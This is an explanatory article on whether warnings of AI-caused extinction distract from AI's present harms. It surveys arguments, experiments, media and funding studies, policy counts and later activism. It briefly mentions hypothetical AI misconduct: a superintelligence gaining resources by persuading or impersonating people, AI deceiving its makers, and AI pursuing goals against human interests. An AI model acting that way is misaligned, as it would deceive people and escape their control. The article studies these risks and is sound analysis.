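Richards and colleagues argue that even a superintelligent AI would need people to supply its electricity, chips and data centres. In their view, it would have no reason to get rid of people until mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making could all run without human workers. Each step towards that, which they call a checkpoint, would give people a chance to intervene.

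*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), by the philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, replies that most of the checkpoints come too late. A machine far cleverer than people could get what it needed by making money on financial markets and persuading or impersonating humans. The promising checkpoint comes earlier, when people decide whether to build such a machine, and the pause letter was an attempt to use it. This reply relies partly on defining a superintelligence as better than people at planning and persuasion, and it does not show that anybody is close to building one.

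Some critics also doubt that the signatories believe their own claim. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* argues that if the industry leaders who signed thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky had called for something close to that two months earlier, so the criticism doesn't apply to him. It is also weaker against someone like Carlsmith, who put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent. A person with that estimate could reasonably prefer research and regulation to an immediate shutdown.

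The complaint that the warnings are a distraction depends partly on doubts about the extinction claim. An alarm in a hospital ward takes nurses away from their patients, but it isn't a distraction if there is a fire. Critics therefore have to show both that the warnings draw attention away from present harms and that they don't deserve that attention.

### The argument as premises and a conclusion

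Swoboda and colleagues tried to turn the complaint into an argument that people could check step by step. They drew on the Nature editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and remarks by Gebru and other critics. One of the co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the group is not neutral. In slightly plainer words, their version runs:

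1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - a. Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
   - b. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing that companies should regulate themselves.
   - c. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - d. Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms AI causes today.
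3. Therefore, talk of existential risk from AI distracts from dealing with those harms.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether the warnings cause it and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

| Claimed effect | Does it happen? | Do the warnings cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes; funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, as money could go to both kinds of risk |
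| Executives dominate and favour self-regulation | Partly; academics and campaigners also speak up | More likely the executives' existing power and resources | It could, but companies in other industries do the same |
| Companies steer discussion to the future | Limited evidence; they also respond to present scandals | Doubtful; whistleblowers accused OpenAI of restricting what staff could tell regulators about risks | Somewhat, if companies played down present harms |
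| Politicians focus on future AI | Recent laws and orders suggest not | Doubtful; California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

They also reject the second premise as it stands, because attention to one problem does not always come at the expense of another. They concede some trade-offs. For example, removing bias and abuse from training data helps with present harms but, on some views, would do little to prevent extinction. Overall, they find the distraction argument "largely unsupported".

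Their analysis is most convincing about causes. Investment in AI boomed after the release of a product that millions of people wanted to use, and governments were listening to technology executives before anyone signed an open letter. The analysis is less convincing elsewhere, because a lack of evidence that the warnings increased investment doesn't rule out that they did. The Californian bill can support either side, since the governor vetoed it, but only after legislators had spent time passing it.

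The reconstruction is also easier to refute than the complaint itself. Its first premise is false if any of the four effects fails to occur, whereas a critic needs only one effect strong enough to draw attention away. Swoboda and colleagues also leave the argument about responsibility out of the reconstruction, and they discuss limited attention, the main point for Richards and colleagues, only in their reply to the second premise. Whether attention to AI's dangers is zero-sum is largely a question for experiments and records of laws and funding, and philosophical analysis can't settle it.

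### Does a small chance of extinction deserve attention?

The philosopher Huw Price, who helped found a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, answered Nature's editors on a different point. He and the historian Matthew Connelly circulated a first version of the reply, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), within a month. In the published version, *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), he accepts for the sake of argument that catastrophe is unlikely, but argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

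His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that the rubber seals might fail in cold weather, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected to a delay. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned afterwards thought the risk was closer to 1 in 100.

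Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude guide to how much risk from AI is acceptable. About 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year come to roughly one accident per 10 million flights, and he argues that the acceptable risk of destroying humanity should certainly be no higher. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent is 500,000 times as high. Even if he overestimated the risk a thousandfold, it would still be 500 times the aviation rate. The comparison is loose, because one figure is for a single flight and the other for several decades, but the gap is large enough to allow for a lot of error.

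Price also argues that the burden of proof falls unequally on the two sides. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people go free because convicting the innocent is worse, and emergency rooms examine many healthy people to avoid missing a heart attack. When a mistake could kill eight billion people, anyone who wants to dismiss a warning needs to be almost certain it is wrong. Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to be that certain, Price writes, since leading AI researchers disagree. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) similarly complained that the editors had dismissed the risk without engaging with it.

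Critics reply that this reasoning could justify almost any fear. Richards and colleagues compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. If an outcome is infinitely bad, its expected harm is infinite at any probability above zero, so it outweighs every ordinary problem.

The comparison works only if the cost of extinction is infinite or close to it. Counting just the people alive today, the expected number of deaths is the probability of extinction multiplied by eight billion:

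- at 5 per cent, 400 million
- at 1 in 10 million, 800
- at 1 in a trillion, 0.008

If the harm from a catastrophe is finite, it can be ignored when it is unlikely enough, as common sense would suggest. The problem returns for some advocates, who also count trillions of possible future lives. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so the comparison with Pascal doesn't apply.

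That answer depends on trusting the experts' figures, which Whittaker, Bender and Hanna refuse to do. Price replies that decisions about new risks always rely on rough expert judgement, since nobody can run large trials of a disaster. But he admits that the shuttle engineers had a stronger claim to expertise than AI researchers do, because the engineers had designed the part that failed, while nobody has yet built the machine that worries the researchers.

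Price's rule can identify risks worth studying, but many dangers meet its low threshold, and it doesn't show how much of a budget each should get. Richards and colleagues mention asteroids, which have caused mass extinction before but receive relatively little government spending because a strike is improbable. They support some research on extinction by AI, so their position is closer to Price's than the dispute suggests, but they object to making it one of the world's highest priorities. Price's argument therefore works well against an editorial's call to stop talking about doomsday, but less well against the Noema essay.

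### Can the two worries help each other?

Price asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), doctoral researchers Brauner and Chan argued that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Regulators who learn to inspect a hiring program, for instance, would have staff and legal powers they could later use on a more dangerous system. Price adds that early choices about a technology can constrain later ones, so bad rules today may be hard to undo.

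Public concern could work in the same way, and learning about one danger of AI may not make people less worried about others. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that thinking about an AI catastrophe leads people to consider a wide range of risks, because many different failures could cause one. Even Richards and colleagues acknowledge that talk of a rogue superintelligence draws policymakers' attention to AI safety, though they fear that such an emotive subject may backfire.

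Some critics go further and argue that fixing human failings would be enough to deal with the danger. In their view, AI becomes dangerous through careless design, misuse or weak regulation, which societies already have good reasons to address. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. They reply that someone would still have to study the catastrophic scenarios to find out which failings matter most, and that people may be unable to correct them well enough or soon enough.

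The hope that worries about extinction and present harms reinforce each other rests on a causal claim, as the distraction hypothesis does, and needs the same kind of evidence. It also has exceptions, such as restrictions on openly released models, which are meant to guard against extinction but might hinder work on present harms. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic who had argued that the warnings were a distraction, has since said publicly that he was wrong.

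### Is the real dispute about the size of the risk?

People who agree on little else have made the distraction argument, though it is often described as the AI ethics camp's case against the AI safety camp. Ng thinks AI is a huge benefit to society, while Bender and Hanna see mostly harm. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made a similar complaint. The week Meyer heard Whittaker speak, the investor Marc Andreessen also dismissed the extinction warnings as unscientific. Whittaker wanted tighter control of technology companies, whereas Andreessen wanted everybody to build AI as fast as possible. Critics can therefore reject the warnings as a distraction without committing to act on present harms.

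Bristow and colleagues reject the picture of two camps and think that lumping people together makes the quarrel worse. Ethics researchers complain that companies punished some of them for raising problems and now publicise the safety camp's concerns. Safety researchers complain that critics answer them with words such as "fetish" and "pseudo-religious" instead of arguments. Some safety researchers compare working only on present harms to rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. Clearing up these misunderstandings could make cooperation easier, but it would not remove the disagreement Bristow and colleagues place near the root of the dispute, over whether anyone will build AI that people can't control.

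Erich Grunewald, an AI governance researcher whose work Swoboda and colleagues cite, argues that the disagreement that matters is over how likely extinction is. If there were proof of a greater than 10 per cent chance of everybody dying within a few decades, everyone would agree that preventing it should be a priority, and if people could be confident that the chance was minuscule, it would deserve no attention outside fiction and philosophy. People who agreed about the probability would therefore have little reason to argue about distraction. Grunewald, who places himself nearer the safety camp, also thinks that the contrast between present and future harms is misleading, because critics mainly object that extinction is speculative and would probably object less to a well-established danger ten years away.

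He argues that people who fear extinction debate its probability endlessly but seldom look closely at other harms. People who work on present harms, he says, with some notable exceptions, illustrate them with anecdotes and rarely estimate how large they are. Without both estimates, nobody can say how much attention each problem deserves.

Grunewald is probably right about the extreme cases, but many people's estimates lie between them. Two legislators who both put the risk at 1 per cent could still disagree if one wanted to protect the most people and the other wanted to help those worst off now. They would also have to vote on budgets long before the experts agreed on a number. The argument about responsibility would still apply even if everyone agreed on the probability. A 10 per cent chance of extinction would make it more important to know which companies were building the systems and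 who had the power to stop them.

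## Did the warnings draw concern, money or laws away from present harms?

Reading that AI could cause human extinction does not seem to make people worry less about its present harms. It is harder to tell whether the warnings took attention, money or legislators' time away from those harms, but the records show little sign that they did. In the year after ChatGPT's release, newspapers published more about present harms, foundations made new grants for work on them, and American legislators wrote bills about them.

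This growth doesn't refute the distraction hypothesis, because it might have been faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. A charity whose income rises from $1 million to $2 million has still lost out if it would otherwise have raised $3 million. A good test therefore needs an estimate of what would have happened without the warnings. Experiments on individual readers can provide one, but the evidence on newspapers, foundations and governments consists mostly of before-and-after comparisons and counts.

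### Do readers worry less about present harms?

The best evidence on worry comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, and preregistered their hypotheses (recorded them before collecting the data). The first experiment, on 1 February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

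Three groups of participants saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines. The first group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, the second's were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be. If extinction warnings distract people from present harms, the first group should have given those harms lower ratings.

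| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of the extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
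| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four would appear to be supported by chance even if all were false, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

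The extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe on the five-point scale. They did not lower people's ratings of its capacity to cause present harms. In the first study they raised those ratings too, perhaps because an alarming story about AI makes the whole technology seem more dangerous. The third study found smaller rises that could easily be due to chance.

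One result points towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the threshold, which is not reason enough to dismiss the result. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study partly to check their earlier findings, and there the rating rose by 0.11 points. The plausible range for the true effect in the third study, calculated from their unadjusted p-value, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4.

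The third study deserves more weight. It was larger, and its participants rated every statement about present harms, while those in the second rated only one, chosen at random. But half the participants in the second study were British and none in the third were, so there may still have been a fall in Britain alone.

In the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is odd if they took a threat to humanity literally. The impact ratings may therefore be a rough measure of how bad people think an outcome would be, and they produced the only result suggesting that the warnings distract from present harms.

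These experiments measured the effect of reading five headlines once, not the effect of months of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi recruited their participants through Prolific and balanced the samples by gender and ideology, but volunteers for online surveys are not a random sample of the public. They also had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep differences in style from affecting the results, but this may have removed some of what made the originals striking. By 2024, the control group had also lived through a year of extinction warnings.

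The most important limitation is that Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, not attention. They asked everyone about present harms, which brought those harms to mind even for people who had stopped thinking about them. Their experiments also left out competition for space, because the extinction headlines did not replace anything. On a real front page, a story about extinction may replace one about facial recognition.

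The article's title says that the warnings "do not distract". Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

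Quinnipiac University's polls are consistent with the experiments. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was about the same after Jacob Coxon's thread as in March. The question was about AI in general, so this is only a rough check, but heavy news coverage of extinction evidently did not make people feel much better about everyday AI.

### Can attention fall while worry stays the same?

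Studies of the COVID-19 pandemic suggest that people can pay less attention to a danger without worrying about it less. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used the pandemic as a natural experiment, surveying people in the United States, Italy and China and tracking news and Twitter. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not.

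Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found that the proportion of links Americans shared on Facebook that mentioned climate change or global warming fell by 80 per cent early in the Covid-19 pandemic. It was 0.25 per cent on a typical day between August 2019 and late March 2020, and 0.05 per cent over the next four and a half months. The number of climate links fell too, so the drop was not just the effect of people sharing more links about the virus. Climate links briefly became more common again that autumn, during a record wildfire season.

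Worry about climate change was steadier. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that their concern had diminished. In June 2020, respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than the virus.

Worry about one threat may reduce worry about another in some circumstances, even if Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this with AI. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* reports that people saw air pollution as less of a risk during the pandemic, and that their lower exposure to it did not explain the change. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed and cites findings that worry about climate change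 falls during armed conflicts.

The studies of climate change and COVID-19 show why the critics could be right even if concern about present harms has held steady. A legislator may be as worried about biased police software as she was last year, but never write her bill on it because she spent the spring preparing for a hearing on superintelligence.

They do not show that this has happened with AI. The pandemic closed schools and killed people whom respondents knew, and few other subjects could worry them as much. COVID-19 and climate change are also separate subjects, whereas extinction warnings and biased software are both about AI. An editor who hires an AI reporter because of the extinction warnings will probably get stories about bias as well.

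### What people searched for

In December 2023, Grunewald published *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, which used data on Google searches and Twitter followers to look for signs that present harms had lost attention. In the analysis, he disclosed that he was closer to the safety camp.

He examined searches for 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright, five prominent critics and five organisations. Interest in most of them was higher after the burst of extinction coverage in spring 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's release and that coverage. But interest in AI as a whole was also rising, which could have hidden any loss of interest in these topics caused by the warnings.

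Grunewald used a simple causal model to separate the two. He assumed that searches for a topic such as copyright depend on interest in extinction risk, general interest in AI and other influences he could not observe. He accounted for general interest in AI because it also affects interest in extinction risk. He then estimated how much searches for each topic changed when searches for extinction risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation.

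| Search topic | Estimated effect of extinction interest (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

The table leaves out nine topics whose estimates were too close to zero to show an effect. The extinction warnings apparently increased searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League and reduced searches for copyright and AI ethics. A fall of 0.3 standard deviations would take a topic from the middle of its usual range to about the 38th percentile. Grunewald names copyright, but not AI ethics, as a possible exception to his conclusion, although his interval for AI ethics is also entirely below zero.

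Both negative results are weak. Most searches about copyright have nothing to do with AI, as Grunewald acknowledges. The estimate for AI ethics is small, and the model also produced a negative estimate of the same size for Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Interest in extinction risk seems unlikely to reduce interest in him, so effects of about 0.1 may be errors.

The positive results depend on the same doubtful assumption, that the unobserved influences on each topic are independent. The pause letter probably violated this assumption by prompting both searches about extinction and a reply from Bender and her colleagues that put her in the news. Grunewald grants that the model is inaccurate and calls its results weak evidence.

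Grunewald found that prominent critics seemed to gain Twitter followers faster during and after the extinction coverage, with sudden jumps for Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan. These gains also don't show that present harms got more attention, because reporters often wanted the critics to respond to the extinction claim. A critic who spends an interview explaining why AI will not kill everyone has less time to talk about the harms she works on.

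### What newspapers printed

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, studied opinion articles in Swedish newspapers. They found 318 that mentioned AI between 2000 and October 2023, and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three researchers divided the articles and sorted them by whether the main argument concerned a concrete present problem (short-term risk), a hypothetical or existential danger (long-term risk) or no risk at all.

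They classed 31 articles as short-term risk, 11 as long-term risk and 32 as no risk. All three kinds became more common from January 2023, with the largest increase in articles about short-term risk and a more modest one in those about long-term risk. A few academics wrote most of the long-term risk articles, including one mathematician who wrote four. None of the articles by politicians or campaign groups was about long-term risk. Swedish politicians' newspaper articles therefore give no sign that extinction warnings distracted them, though the politicians seldom wrote about AI's other risks either.

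An exchange in Göteborgs-Posten, a Gothenburg newspaper, suggests how a warning can bring attention to present harms. On 18 February 2023 it published an article accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity. Six days later it published another whose title means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, a co-author of the Swedish study, co-wrote the second article, and a colleague coded it for the study. The article looks like a response to such warnings, and she might not have written it without them.

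Seventy-four articles are too few to estimate the effect of the warnings, and Bruinsma and colleagues did not try to. Articles on short-term risk might have increased even faster without the debate about extinction. But the increase does rule out the simplest version of the complaint, that writers abandoned present harms to write about extinction.

Coverage elsewhere looks similar. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used an OpenAI model to find 16,312 articles that reported negative effects and to sort those effects into categories. Existential risks, which include loss of control leading to war, appeared in 7.2 per cent of the articles, compared with 13.6 per cent for privacy, 13.0 per cent for discrimination and about 25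 per cent for economic risks such as job losses.

When the researchers checked 1,060 of the effects the model had sorted, about 15 per cent were in plainly wrong categories. Even so, if extinction appears in only about one in 14 articles on AI's harms, it can't have taken much space from the rest. The study gives a single figure for nearly three years, so extinction could have dominated for a few weeks, such as those after the pause letter or the Statement on AI Risk. Environmental damage appeared in only 1.9 per cent of the articles, which might support the critics, but the figures don't link that neglect to the extinction warnings.

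A subject can also lose part of its share and still get more coverage, because total coverage is not fixed. Ryazanov and colleagues found that language related to danger rose from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent of the expressions they analysed in AI news after ChatGPT's release, while the number of articles grew a little over sixfold. If the articles stayed about the same length, the amount of danger-related text grew roughly eightfold. Present harms could have lost half their share of that text and still had about four times as much coverage as before.

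### Where the money went

Grunewald also checked whether organisations working on present harms had more trouble raising money after spring 2023. He looked at grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, from two major funders of that work, the Ford and MacArthur Foundations. The grants cover different numbers of years, so annual amounts are easier to compare.

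| Funder and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford to Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over 5 years | $1.33 million over 3 years | $0.11 million to $0.44 million |
| Ford to DAIR | $1.00 million over 3 years | $1.10 million over 2 years | $0.33 million to $0.55 million |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.20 million over 2 years | $0.35 million over 2 years | $0.10 million to $0.18 million |

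In 2023, MacArthur also gave the Algorithmic Justice League a two-year grant of $0.5 million. On 1 November that year, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms, but they didn't say by when.

Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, after the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk. The grants increased its support for two of the best-known groups working on present harms, so the foundation had probably not lost interest in that work. The MacArthur grants are weaker evidence because Grunewald could not tell whether the foundation had awarded them before the warnings became prominent. MacArthur gave DAIR $1 million over two years in 2021, and Grunewald records no renewal, though the foundation could have renewed the grant after he finished his list.

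Large foundations often take months to approve a grant, so a change in their priorities might not have shown up by the end of 2023. The best-known groups would probably also be the last to lose funding. If the warnings diverted money, they may have diverted it from small organisations that never received a first grant, and those organisations wouldn't appear in a list of successful applicants.

Critics also worry about losing people to the safety camp, which they say is better at recruiting students and getting sympathisers into influential jobs. A talented graduate who chooses to study how AI might deceive its makers will probably not spend the same years auditing welfare software, however much money Ford gives to DAIR. To measure this loss, a researcher would have to find out how many such graduates would otherwise have worked on present harms rather than in an unrelated field such as banking.

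### What governments worked on

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was the first big test of the warnings' effect on American policy. It covered bias, fraud, deception, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who had argued that month that a focus on hypothetical harms diverts legislators' attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". Grunewald found that people concerned with present harms criticised it for being hard to enforce or for neglecting how companies develop AI, not for ignoring those harms.

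Between June and November 2023, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on subjects such as privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. The bills show that legislators were still thinking about present harms in the months after the Statement on AI Risk. But introducing a bill is easy, and Grunewald acknowledged that Congress was busy without passing laws.

The Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 is the best example of attention shifting away from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects connected to extinction, while the fourth covered a range of others, including democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or automation, which they thought national governments and existing international processes could handle better. Grunewald accepts this explanation,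 because a danger to the whole world is a natural subject for an international meeting. But the explanation holds only if those other processes do the work. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee complained that the government's approach had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, and asked it to pay more attention to AI's opportunities and near-term risks.

In the most detailed recent count, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 American federal documents about AI, including laws, proposed laws and executive orders, dated between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had assessed whether each document covered each of 24 kinds of risk, and whether it set out detailed measures or just mentioned the risk in passing.

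| Risk | Documents that cover it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human interests | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 |
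| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |

The risk closest to the extinction argument, an AI pursuing its own goals, appears in 38 of the 684 documents, fewer than half as many as mention discrimination. Environmental harm and the effects on inequality and jobs are just as rare, so critics can fairly say that governments neglect some present harms. But too few documents cover AI's goals to explain much of that neglect. If all 38 had covered the environment instead, environmental harm would still appear in at most 76 documents.

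The comparison is less clear if one also counts documents on dangerous capabilities, another major concern of the safety camp. There are 123 of these, more than there are on discrimination, but some may be about cyber attacks and have little to do with extinction.

Hung and colleagues suggest another reason for the neglect of inequality and environmental harm. These risks raise political questions about who should benefit and who should bear the burden, and the many people affected struggle to agree. They would have faced this difficulty even if Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Hinton had never warned about extinction.

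The count has some weaknesses. MIT, whose researchers ran the classification, warns that the AI model tended to find coverage of a risk where there was little or none. The collection also leaves out general laws, such as those against discrimination in hiring, which may do more about present harms than any document on AI. Hung and colleagues give one total for all six years, so readers can't tell whether the share of documents on discrimination fell after the warnings of 2023. The collection also ends almost eight months before Coxon's thread.

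### What would settle the question?

A better experiment would track what people do over months instead of asking what they think after five headlines. Researchers could recruit volunteers to install a browser extension that records which news articles they open and which links they share. For three months, the extension would add a few real posts a week to each volunteer's social media feed. One randomly chosen group would get extinction warnings, another posts about present harms, and a third posts about an unrelated subject such as gardening.

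If the warnings distract people, the first group should read less about present harms than the third. The researchers would need to classify everything the volunteers read to see what the warnings had displaced.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose people open an average of two articles a month on AI's present harms, with a standard deviation of four because a few people open many. Researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of one-tenth, or 0.2 articles. The three groups would total nearly 19,000 people, compared with 10,800 in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments combined.

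Many critics care more about what legislators do than about what the public pays attention to. Researchers could offer a briefing on extinction risk to a random selection of the more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States, and a briefing on an unrelated subject to others. Over the next session, the researchers would count the bills that each group sponsored on extinction risk and on present harms.

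Researchers could express the result as a displacement rate, the number of present-harms bills lost for every extinction bill gained. Suppose one of two equal-sized groups of legislators hears about extinction, then sponsors 30 more bills on it than the other group but 12 fewer on present harms. The displacement rate is 12 divided by 30, or 0.4. A rate of 1 would mean that every extinction bill replaced one on present harms, and a rate of 0 would mean no distraction. If the two concerns help each other, as Huw Price and others hope, the rate would be negative.

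Legislators talk to one another, so some in the comparison group would hear about extinction anyway, and the measured effect would be smaller than the real one. Researchers could reduce this problem by assigning whole legislatures instead of individuals, but they would then have only 50 states to compare. They would also have to choose the briefing's wording and which bills count as addressing present harms, and either camp could dismiss a result it disliked by objecting to those choices. Critics and advocates would therefore have to agree on the choices, and on what result would change their minds, before the first briefing.

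## Did public alarm lead to political action or to backlash?

Both political action and backlash followed the alarm, though much of each had other causes as well. By early December 2026, members of the United States Congress had drafted several bills to restrict advanced AI, but none had become law. Donald Trump called the alarm a hoax and then signed a voluntary safety agreement with AI companies. In April, months before Jacob Coxon's thread, a man who expected AI to end humanity was charged with trying to murder Sam Altman.

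### Why agreement rarely becomes action

Polls since 2023 had found that most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, yet no mass movement had formed by late 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) offers three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI improving itself ever faster seems unrealistic. They also engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives, and no one has experienced an AI takeover.

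Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms operate in warnings about AI. They also discuss an awkward case, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which moved the American public by depicting nuclear war. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That answer supports their third explanation, but the case weakens their first, because the film reminded viewers of death as forcefully as any warning about AI.

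They also cite Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Statement on AI Risk appeared in May 2023, but stayed rare. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on teenage suicides linked to chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages might lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

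This method is called maximum difference scaling. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times it appeared. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so one picked as most compelling 1,400 times and least compelling 700 times would score about 0.2. A message picked equally often as most and least compelling would score zero.

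Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Messages about inequality, mental health and extinction all had negative scores, with extinction last. The abstract claims that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations involved, repeats the claim. But according to the body of the paper, extinction came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

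The test shows how the messages compare but not how well any of them works, because even someone who would never sign a petition about AI had to choose a favourite. Three messages are also a small sample of what campaigners could say about extinction. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's score, which would otherwise have been about zero.

People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but they seldom connected their own prospects to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

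Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want stronger rules on AI. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They therefore have a stake in the subject, but no obvious interest in finding that extinction messages fail. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children, then using the resulting public pressure to push for safety tests, audits and liability rules that would also guard against catastrophe. They acknowledge that legislators might stop at parental controls.

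### Who did organise?

Extinction warnings mobilised a small minority of the public. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in May 2023. The group wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely. Its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and a year later protesters gathered in thirteen countries before an AI summit in Seoul.

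AI company staff also organised. Their July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", made little impression on the public. But Bernie Sanders quoted its warning that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026).

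Some protests against AI are about issues other than extinction. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026. Opponents of AI also campaigned that summer against surveillance cameras, data centres and job losses.

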